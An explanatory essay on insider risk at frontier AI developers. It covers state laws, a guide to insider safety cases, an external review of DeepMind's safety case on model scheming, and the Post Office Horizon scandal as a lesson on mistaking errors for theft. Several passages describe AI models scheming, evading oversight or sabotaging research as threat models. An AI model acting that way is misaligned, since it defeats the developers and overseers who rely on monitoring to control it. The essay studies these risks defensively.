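California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, have nearly identical texts, according to Delaney and colleagues. Both require developers of frontier models to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers must also consider whether their safeguards are adequate before using a model extensively inside the company, and they must report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.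 SB 53 also requires them to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company.

Neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan. A company has to follow its own plan, but it could probably comply even if that plan openly left out sophisticated insiders. These laws mainly put a company's assumptions on record, where others can challenge them.

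SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If a company doesn't yet know by the deadline whether an employee made a mistake or meant to do harm, its first report should describe what happened and leave the motive open.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide to help developers satisfy all three sets of rules with one kind of report. It covers models that developers use internally, which may be more capable than their public ones or lack the usual safety filters. The guide considers two sources of danger, which are models that misbehave on their own and insiders who misuse, steal or tamper with models. For each, the developer should make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the risk is acceptably low. The argument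 has three parts, which for insiders look like this:

| Part | Question | Evidence the guide asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Does the insider have the ability to cause serious harm? | Experiments comparing the internal model with public ones; tests of its biological, chemical and hacking abilities; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff |
| Motive | Is the insider inclined to cause harm? | Background checks for high-risk roles; breaches of security rules; how the company flags worrying behaviour, and how many people it has flagged |
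| Opportunity | Could the insider do it undetected? | How many people have each type of access; logging and monitoring; approval by several people for sensitive actions; tests in which experts play a malicious insider |

Evidence about means goes out of date fastest. An internal model that adds little to what public models can do in spring may add a great deal by autumn. Evidence about opportunity lasts longer if the company keeps testing its controls, and some of it is easy to count. If 500 people can copy the weights without anyone's approval, a regulator can see a problem without knowing anything about their characters.

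Motive is the hardest part to document. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number of flagged employees as evidence of safety if vetting is thorough and deterrence is strong. But a company that barely monitors its employees will also flag very few of them. The number is stronger evidence if the company also reports how it monitored employees and whether it caught staff who posed as malicious insiders in a test.

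The guide covers only harm that insiders cause through internal models. An act like the one alleged against the ByteDance intern would, at a frontier developer, count as sabotage of AI research, one of the three outcomes the guide is meant to prevent. The guide would not cover Ding's theft of data-centre designs. This limit is reasonable for a guide about models, but a company shouldn't mistake a report that follows the guide for a full account of its insider risk.

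### Whether the guide leaves room for employee error

Delaney and colleagues exclude accidental failures by models, such as faulty code from a model that attempted a task beyond its ability, because they focus on "intentional or goal-directed risks". They don't explicitly exclude accidents by employees. But in their scheme, harm requires means, motive and opportunity together. An employee who makes a mistake has no motive, so a strict reader could conclude that she poses no risk.

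An invented example shows what this could hide. At one company, 500 people can copy a model's weights. In a typical year, 1 in 1,000 of them would steal the weights, and 1 in 100 would accidentally leave a copy where outsiders could reach it. The company can therefore expect 0.5 thefts and 5 accidental exposures a year.

| Measure | Expected thefts a year | Expected accidental exposures a year |
|---|---|---|
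| None | 0.5 | 5 |
| Vetting that removes four in five would-be thieves | 0.1 | 5 |
| Cutting access from 500 people to 50 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Better vetting greatly strengthens the company's argument about motive but doesn't prevent accidents. Cutting access reduces the harm from both malice and accidents by 90 per cent, assuming that the remaining 50 people are no more careless or dishonest than those who lose access. A theft would probably do more damage than most accidents, since not every exposed copy gets downloaded. Even so, a report that discussed only malice would leave out accidents, which are more frequent.

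One provision in the guide does cover well-meaning staff. Under it, companies should report employees who disregard or violate security protocols, "whether or not malicious intent was established". That would include the engineer who skipped a review because a customer was waiting. However, the guide lists such violations under motive, as if they showed an inclination to do harm. If 20 engineers skip reviews on Friday evenings, the more likely explanation is that nobody is available to review their work.

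An engineer who makes an honest mistake without breaking a protocol is even less visible. She would appear only if her mistake led to a security breach, which the guide counts under opportunity. By then, the company has missed the chance to learn from earlier near misses.

Developers could fix this by adding a fourth question about what might lead someone to cause harm without meaning to. They could answer it with records many already keep, such as failed isolation tests, emergency overrides and unreviewed changes to access lists.

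### A separate class for well-meaning employees

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), based on about four person-months of work, treats employee error as a danger in its own right. DeepMind's 2025 safety case argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind said the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggested that it didn't have both.

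The reviewers made their own list of ways a model used inside the company could cause severe harm. In one class, employees trigger the harm unintentionally by creating unsafe conditions, for example by giving the model more access than its task requires. The model then does not need to evade oversight or work out its situation, because a person has already removed the obstacle. DeepMind's tests could be entirely accurate and still not address this danger.

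Barrett and colleagues say that developers should expect human error as a matter of course. Another of their classes covers companies that come to rely so heavily on AI that people gradually stop understanding and checking its work. This gradual loss of oversight is closer to the routine violations in hospitals and factories.

They also challenge DeepMind's premise that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, citing two accidents that didn't require anyone to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

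The reviewers count an incident as severe if it costs more than $1 billion, kills at least 100 people or causes thousands of casualties. The first example, CrowdStrike's update, clearly qualifies because it cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Knight Capital doesn't qualify because it lost less than $500 million, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim that such harm can't happen.

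DeepMind's headline claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. This was broader than its safety case, which DeepMind could fairly say was about scheming and never claimed to cover careless staff. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether it had relied on the safety case in deciding to use the model. They judge harm triggered by employees moderately plausible but do not quantify it.

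Anthropic's disclosure of its misconfigured tests, three months after the review appeared, made that judgement look reasonable. In those tests, staff had unknowingly created the kind of unsafe conditions that the reviewers' class covers.

### Why insider evidence should go to regulators in confidence

Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers send their evidence about insiders to regulators in a confidential annex and publish more of their evidence about misbehaving models. A public description of who gets vetted, what the monitors look for and which actions need approval could help a malicious employee plan around these controls. For the same reason, companies rarely publish penetration test results.

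This advice is sound for the details of detection. If a company looks closely only at downloads above a certain size, it has good reason not to publish that size. But secrecy is a limited defence, because a long-serving engineer may have learned the figure at work. Secrecy also leaves all the checking to the regulator, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reports are only as valuable as the regulator's ability to assess them.

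Some information about insiders needs less secrecy than the rest. Anthropic disclosed that its defences do not extend to sophisticated insiders. That seems to have been the right choice, since a foreign intelligence service would probably have assumed this already, while the public might not have. A company could also safely publish how many people have access to its model weights, rounded to the nearest hundred.

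Companies should usually publish evidence about honest errors once they have fixed the problem. A thief gains little from learning that an engineer once left a test network open and that the company now checks every network before use, but other developers could gain a lot, especially if they use the same contractor. If companies put employee errors in the confidential annex because they concern employees, they may repeat each other's accidents.

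### What it costs to plan for malice

Controls against malicious staff also slow down honest staff. If researchers need to copy weights 200 times a week and each approval takes a colleague 15 minutes, approvals take 50 hours a week, more than one person's full-time job. Researchers also lose time waiting, and some will look for a way around the rule. A company can reduce the delay by requiring approval only where one person could do exceptional damage, such as for its most capable models and the code that trains them.

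Another drawback of surveillance is that most of the people it flags will be innocent. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, two of whom are malicious, and its monitoring flags 90 per cent of malicious employees and 2 per cent of innocent ones each year. On average it will flag about 42 people a year, of whom about 40 are innocent. A flag is therefore a good reason to check the records and ask what the employee was working on, but it is far too weak to support an accusation.

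Employees who expect suspicion may stop reporting their own mistakes. An engineer who realises she left a test network open can limit the damage by telling someone at once. If her report goes to the team that hunts for spies, she may instead close the connection and hope nobody noticed. Someone under blackmail has even more to fear from coming forward, although the company most needs to hear from her before she acts. Delaney and colleagues ask companies whether they have confidential channels for employees who believe someone is targeting them. A similar channel for mistakes, run by people outside the security team, would probably help too.

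The main argument for accepting these drawbacks is that some insider attacks can't be undone. A company can't recall stolen weights the way it can withdraw a faulty release, and whoever has the weights can train away the model's safety measures. Ding's conviction also shows that theft by AI staff is a real problem.

Some controls protect against insiders without monitoring anyone. Reese and colleagues describe Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a system for running AI models that regularly replaces its computing environments with fresh ones. Each refresh erases insiders' hidden changes, as well as experiments that engineers forgot to remove. This wouldn't help if an insider could alter the master copy, so changes to that copy would still need a second person's approval.

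Developers should probably start with controls of this kind and tighter limits on access, since these also prevent accidents and don't require anyone to judge an employee's character. Close monitoring of individuals is easier to justify for the few people who could still do irreversible damage alone.

### Whistleblowers and thieves

Monitoring software may have trouble distinguishing a whistleblower from a thief. An employee who copies a safety report for a regulator and one who copies a chip design for a competitor may both open files outside their usual work and send them out of the company. They differ in what they took, who received it and what they meant that person to do with it. Ding took designs that he could use in his own business, and concealed that business from Google. An employee who shows a regulator that her company skipped a required review is exposing a bypass of a control,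 and the company shouldn't record her as having bypassed one herself.

The law protects only some of these disclosures. For staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, SB 53 goes beyond the usual protection for reports of illegal activity. The developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, whether they report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. A person who posted the model's weights online to prove a point would be in a very different position, because this could do as much harm as a theft.

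Companies can build this distinction into their insider programmes by stating in their security policies that a lawful report to an authority is not a violation. Otherwise, a company that follows Delaney and colleagues' guide might record whistleblowing as a security violation, which the guide treats as evidence about motive. The company can also forbid its security team to search the logs to find out who contacted a regulator. If a case seems to involve both a lawful report and a theft, someone independent of the managers named in the report should decide what the security team may examine.

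Whistleblowers are especially useful against the insiders whom monitoring is least likely to catch. An executive who can override a security control may also have authority over the people who monitor it. The engineer who carries out the executive's instructions could be the only person who knows what happened and is willing to object. But she is unlikely to speak up if she expects the company to treat her as a thief.

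## The Post Office Horizon case: software faults treated as theft

UK Post Office branches kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu. For years, when Horizon showed that cash was missing, the Post Office generally blamed whoever ran the branch, and it treated many of the people who reported unexplained losses as if they had stolen the money. Hundreds of people got criminal records for losses that may have been software errors.

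### How Horizon made money disappear

Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run post office branches under contract, often inside a shop. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock it should hold. If the subpostmaster counted less cash than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

A shortfall can come from a miscount, an extra £20 note handed to a customer or theft by an assistant. A software fault could also create one by raising Horizon's figure for the cash in the till while the actual cash stayed the same. In 2015 a subpostmistress from Dalmellington, in Scotland, recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen didn't clear, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the same delivery four times, and her branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

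After 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, the High Court (2019) found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls. An appendix to Mr Justice Fraser's judgment, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), gives the years in which branches experienced each fault. The first fault listed, a mismatch between receipts and payments, removed a discrepancy from the branch's screen but left it in the central records, so the subpostmaster thought the accounts balanced.

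Fraser also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete a branch's transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had long denied that this was possible. In the older version of Horizon, a transaction that Fujitsu inserted could look as though the subpostmaster had entered it, so an investigator who saw a subpostmaster's user name beside an entry couldn't be sure the subpostmaster had made it.

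### Why the branch operator had to pay

According to 2 Hare Court (2021), a set of barristers' chambers, the Post Office held subpostmasters liable for any shortfall that Horizon showed, even if they could not explain it. Fraser rejected this reading of the main contract in an earlier judgment in the same litigation. The contract made subpostmasters responsible for losses caused by their own carelessness or error and for losses caused by their assistants, so it did not make them liable for a loss that existed only in the software.

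The accounting routine made shortfalls hard to dispute. Before a subpostmaster could start a new trading period, she had to accept Horizon's figure and either pay the difference or agree to pay it later. She could phone a helpline, but she couldn't record a dispute in Horizon. Some subpostmasters couldn't afford to pay and hoped the error would correct itself, so they falsely declared that they had the missing cash, which could be a crime.

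Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, says one shortfall of about £2,000 doubled while she was following the helpline's instructions. By 2006 Horizon showed she owed more than £36,000. The Post Office's investigator reported that he could find no evidence of theft, but the Post Office charged her with it. It dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting, on condition that she repaid the money and didn't blame Horizon.

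### What the Post Office treated as proof

The Post Office was the alleged victim in these cases, but it also investigated and prosecuted them. Its evidence typically consisted of the shortfall, false accounts that the subpostmaster had signed, and sometimes her guilty plea or her payments towards the debt. None of this showed that money had left the branch. An innocent person might sign false accounts to keep her business open, cover the shortfall to keep her job, and plead guilty to a lesser charge to stay out of prison.

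Fujitsu held a more detailed record of each branch's transactions, which might have revealed a duplicated delivery like the one at Dalmellington. In many cases the Post Office prosecuted without obtaining that record.

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions appealed in *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), including Hamilton's. The other three appeals failed because those prosecutions hadn't depended on Horizon being reliable. Solicitors Journal's *Going postal* explains that the judges accepted Fraser's findings about Horizon and held that the Post Office had failed to investigate properly or disclose what it should have. They ruled that these failures had made a fair trial impossible, even for people who had pleaded guilty, and that the prosecutions were an affront to the conscience of the court.

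Société Générale's staff closed alerts about Kerviel because they accepted his explanations for apparent errors. The Post Office made the opposite mistake and assumed that shortfalls were due to dishonesty. Neither organisation made enough use of records that the person in question couldn't have written.

### The convictions and the harm

Sources count the victims differently, partly because the Post Office wasn't the only prosecutor. Rowe, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, reports more than 700 convictions between 1999 and 2015 and around 1,000 wrongful prosecutions. The BBC puts the number of people wrongly accused at more than 900. The Department for Work and Pensions also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support, and was still reviewing those cases in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *'It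 beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

Some victims lost their savings, homes or marriages. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), the victims ranged from people held liable for small sums to people wrongly imprisoned, and Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, called their ordeal "disastrous". In the first volume of his final report, published in July 2025, he found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result, and at least 59 had contemplated suicide, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. He also found that the Post Office's leaders maintained that the system was accurate when they should have known it was faulty.

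Williams plans to publish the remaining volumes together, after giving the people he criticises a chance to respond, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's website. Rowe reports that police are concentrating on 15 suspects and have interviewed 12 of them under caution, but may not finish preparing files for prosecutors until late 2027 or early 2028. By 30 September 2026 Horizon victims had received about £1.73 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The government has also ordered an independent investigation of the software that branches used before Horizon.

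### Working out how many shortfalls are thefts

Even an investigator who knows nothing about a particular subpostmaster can estimate how likely a shortfall is to be theft. Suppose a company has 10,000 branches. In a year, the operators of 0.5 per cent of them steal money, and 3 per cent suffer a false shortfall because of a software fault. If every theft produces a shortfall, and the two never happen at the same branch, the company will see:

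| Branches | Number | Shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| Operator steals | 50 | 50 |
| Software fault | 300 | 300 |
| Neither | 9,650 | 0 |

Only 50 of the 350 branches with a shortfall, about 14 per cent, are run by a thief. A company that prosecuted all 350 operators would accuse six innocent people for every guilty one.

This can happen even when the software looks reliable. If it gets 399 of every 400 monthly accounts right, about 3 per cent of branches will have at least one false shortfall in a year. Managers who see that almost all the accounts balance may conclude that a subpostmaster who blames the computer is making excuses. But the relevant figure is the share of shortfalls that are false, not the share of all accounts that are wrong.

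An investigator who assumes the software is always right treats the 3 per cent as zero. All 350 shortfalls then look like thefts, and the company will think 3.5 per cent of its operators steal each year, seven times the true figure. If the courts accept the company's records, the convictions will seem to confirm the assumption.

Further evidence can change the estimate a lot, but only if it is more common among thieves than among innocent operators. Suppose 90 per cent of the thieves and 30 per cent of the innocent operators with a shortfall sign false accounts. That leaves 45 thieves and 90 innocent people, so a false signature raises the chance of theft from 14 per cent to only 33 per cent. Now suppose investigators find unexplained money in the bank accounts of 60 per cent of the thieves but only 2 per cent of the innocent. Then 27 thieves and about two innocent people would have both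 a false signature and unexplained money, and the chance of theft in that group would be about 94 per cent. This assumes the two kinds of evidence are independent among thieves and among innocent operators.

A company won't know the 3 per cent figure in advance, but it can estimate it. It could run known transactions through a sample of branches and see whether the accounts balance, or compare reported shortfalls with records of the cash that arrived. It should do this if shortfalls rise soon after it installs new software. The software might be detecting thefts that used to go unnoticed, but it might equally be faulty.

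In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining Horizon convictions by statute because individual appeals were taking too long. Ministers accepted that this would probably clear some people who had stolen. That was reasonable if most of the convicted were innocent and nobody could reliably identify the guilty.

### The presumption that computers work

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record, including prosecutors, to show that the computer was working properly and that nobody had misused it. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, on the Law Commission's recommendation and with the Post Office's support, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Courts in England and Wales now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice explained in its call for evidence on changing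 the rule, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

A defendant can rebut the presumption that the computer was working, but she may need records that only her accuser holds. In *Government calls for expert views on computer evidence*, Hamilton told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove the computer was working.

It is unclear how much the legal presumption that computers work correctly contributed to the Horizon convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, as far as its author knows, nobody quoted it in a subpostmaster's case. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a different presumption wouldn't have prevented. But the presumption may still have shaped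 what lawyers thought they needed to ask for. If the Post Office had been required to show that Horizon was working, it would have had a reason to look at Fujitsu's records before charging anyone.

The ministry is concerned that reform could delay trials by requiring proof that every device worked, since computers now produce much of the evidence, including text messages in rape cases. It has suggested treating text messages differently from the output of specialised software. That seems sensible, because a text message is mostly a copy of what somebody wrote, whereas Horizon calculated the shortfalls itself.

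In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill, but withdrew her amendment after a minister hinted at another solution (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). By 10 March the government planned to use the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, and peers understood that the presumption would stay. Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could challenge a system without access to it (Hansard, 2026). The bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026 that spring.

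Companies can adopt the same presumption without noticing. If the log for the chat filter shows an unreviewed release under an engineer's name, her manager may expect her to prove that the log is wrong. She probably can't, because her employer holds the provenance records and the release tool's fault reports. The manager should first ask the people who run the tool whether it has ever attached the wrong name to a release, and have someone else check their answer.

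### Reason's test of culpability

Once an investigator has good reason to think the engineer did release the change, they can ask how far she was to blame. James Reason set out a series of questions for this in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), and the investigator stops at the first one that settles the matter.

| Question | What the answer suggests |
|---|---|
| Did she intend both the act and the harm? | If so, sabotage |
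| Was she under the influence of alcohol or drugs? | If so, the blame depends partly on whether she had a medical reason |
| Did she knowingly break a safety rule? | If so, possibly recklessness, but only if the rule was clear, correct and workable |
| Would a similar colleague probably have done the same? | If not, possibly negligence, unless poor training or inexperience explains it |
| Does she have a history of unsafe acts? | If so, she may need training or advice; either way, she isn't to blame |

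An engineer who releases the wrong copy of the filter by accident reaches the fourth question. If the two copies sat in folders with nearly identical names, a colleague could easily have made the same mistake, and the company should rename the folders. The engineer who skips a review for a customer stops at the third question. Reason would put much of the responsibility on the company if no reviewer works on Friday evenings, but the engineer was possibly reckless if a reviewer was sitting at the next desk.

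Reason's first question assumes the investigator already knows what happened. The Post Office could have asked whether Hamilton intended the loss, but it hadn't established that there was a loss. An investigator should therefore first confirm the harm and the act from a source other than the system that raised the alarm.

The test is easier to apply to her false accounts. She knew the figures were wrong, so the answer to the third question is yes. But the Post Office gave her no workable way to keep her branch open while disputing the debt. James Reason would probably call that a violation caused by the system, which warrants a dispute procedure more than a prosecution.

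### The substitution test

The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason took from the aviation specialist Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines a colleague with similar training and experience in the same circumstances, with only the information the engineer had at the time. If the colleague would probably have behaved the same way, punishing the engineer will do little to prevent the next accident.

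Asking real colleagues is better than imagining one. If the company shows 10 engineers the screen as it looked on Friday evening, without telling them what happened next, and six choose the wrong folder, that is good evidence of an honest error, or at least of a badly designed screen. If the engineers already know the filter failed all weekend, more of them will probably say they would have noticed the danger.

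The test also works poorly for bad habits that everyone shares. If all the nurses scan spare wristbands, each of them would pass. That may be a fair verdict on any one nurse, but the practice is still unsafe and the hospital has to change it.

The most useful comparison in the Horizon case was between branches. A subpostmaster who signs false accounts looks dishonest if she is the only one in her district, but when hundreds across the country do so after installing the same software, the software needs investigating. Each subpostmaster could see only her own branch, and many recall the Post Office telling them that nobody else had a problem. Only the Post Office and Fujitsu could have compared branches, so they had a duty to do it.

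### Evidence of intent

A saboteur who plants a flaw that looks like a typing error may pass the substitution test too, because any colleague could have made one. To tell her apart from an honest engineer, an investigator needs evidence that doesn't depend on how the error looks.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| What she could see at the time | Whether she had the information to notice the problem | Whether she noticed or understood it |
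| Earlier warnings | That she knew of the danger, or had reported it herself | Her motive, since an insider can report a fault to prepare an excuse |
| Common practice | Whether colleagues take the same shortcut | That her use of the shortcut was innocent |
| Concealment | That she didn't want somebody to find out | What she was hiding, or why |
| Gain | A possible motive | Innocence when there is none, since a saboteur may act from a grievance |
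| Logs held by someone else | What happened and when, in a record she couldn't edit | Who was at the keyboard, or what that person wanted |

The significance of concealment depends heavily on what people fear, although it often looks like the most damning of these signs. An engineer who deletes a log entry may be hiding sabotage, or she may be hiding a typing error because her last manager dismissed somebody for one. Subpostmasters hid shortfalls because they could lose their businesses by admitting them. Concealment is stronger evidence of bad intent where people can safely report mistakes, since an honest person then has less to hide. It is also stronger evidence if it came before the harm. An engineer who switches off logging the day before she releases a flaw is much harder to excuse than one who panics and hides the flaw the day after.

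A payment from a competitor just before the release is strong evidence of malice if investigators can rule out an innocent reason for it, but finding no payment is only weak evidence of honesty, because the operator may have hidden it or wanted revenge. At the Post Office, though, the charge was theft. Somebody who steals £36,000 usually spends it or puts it somewhere, so failing to find the money should have been stronger evidence of innocence.

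Records held by someone else are less trustworthy when the holder has a stake in what they show. Fujitsu kept records that subpostmasters couldn't edit, but it also had a commercial interest in Horizon's reputation. According to a news report archived by News Sniffer, Fraser had "very grave concerns" about the truthfulness of evidence that Fujitsu employees gave other courts about Horizon's bugs, and he referred the matter to the Director of Public Prosecutions. For the filter, the best record might be one that a separate security team keeps and that neither the engineer nor the people who built the release tool can alter.

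An investigator may also notice that the error was suspiciously convenient. This is weaker evidence of sabotage than it seems, because the investigator picked out the coincidence after seeing what happened. Suppose 1 in 100 harmful errors disables the filter completely and 1 in 20 escapes review. If the two are unrelated, only 1 in 2,000 errors will do both, and a company with 10 harmful errors a year would expect that once in 200 years. But if 50 other combinations would have seemed equally suspicious, one of them will turn up about every four years without any sabotage. The coincidence still justifies a closer look at the engineer's drafts and searches, which might show that she had been studying which changes escape review.

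Sometimes the evidence won't settle the question, because a patient insider can take care to see nothing, gain nothing and use only the shortcuts everyone takes. The company can still repair the filter, require a second approver and, if the possible harm is serious, temporarily limit the engineer's access without accusing her. It needs much stronger evidence to dismiss her, and even stronger evidence to prosecute her.

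### Just culture and who draws the line

Much of the best evidence in these cases comes from people who report their own mistakes, and they will do so more readily if they don't expect punishment. Reason helped to popularise the term "just culture" for a policy that protects people who report honest errors but not those who act recklessly or maliciously. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who developed the idea for hospitals, recommends consoling people who make errors, coaching those who take risks without recognising them, and disciplining those who knowingly take unjustifiable risks.

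Aviation has gone furthest in writing such policies down. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before passing on the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty when a pilot breaks a rule inadvertently and reports it within 10 days, but not for crimes or deliberate violations. The European Union's 2014 regulation on reporting aviation incidents protects people whose actions were in keeping with their training and experience, but excludes gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts.

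The hurried engineer skipped the review on purpose, so a strict reader of these exclusions might call it a wilful violation and deny her protection. She may then keep quiet about the shortcut, and the company won't learn that it needs a reviewer on Friday evenings. Marx's approach would probably be to coach her, at least the first time. A company should say in advance which approach it will take.

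Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, raises a more basic objection in *Just Culture* (2007). He argues that somebody has to decide whether an act was an error or negligence, usually after seeing how much harm it did, so who has the power to draw the line matters more than where the policy draws it. A manager who decides whether a rule was workable may have written it herself, which gives her an obvious reason to find the engineer reckless. Dekker prefers a restorative approach, which means working out who was hurt, what they need and who should provide it.

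Defenders of just culture can reply that someone will decide which acts are culpable even without a policy, and that person may be an angry manager. Written questions give the engineer a standard to appeal to, and a panel that includes her peers and excludes anyone responsible for the rule can answer them. Reason also argues that a blanket amnesty would lose the respect of staff, who know that a few of their colleagues are reckless. Dekker's questions are a useful addition when everyone accepts that the act was honest, but they offer little protection against a saboteur, who can apologise convincingly and keep her access.

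I think the defenders make the stronger case about having a line, and Dekker about who should draw it.

A just culture policy would have done little for the subpostmasters if only the Post Office had applied it, because the Post Office believed they were thieves, and no such policy protects theft. The subpostmasters needed somebody outside the Post Office to check whether any money was missing.
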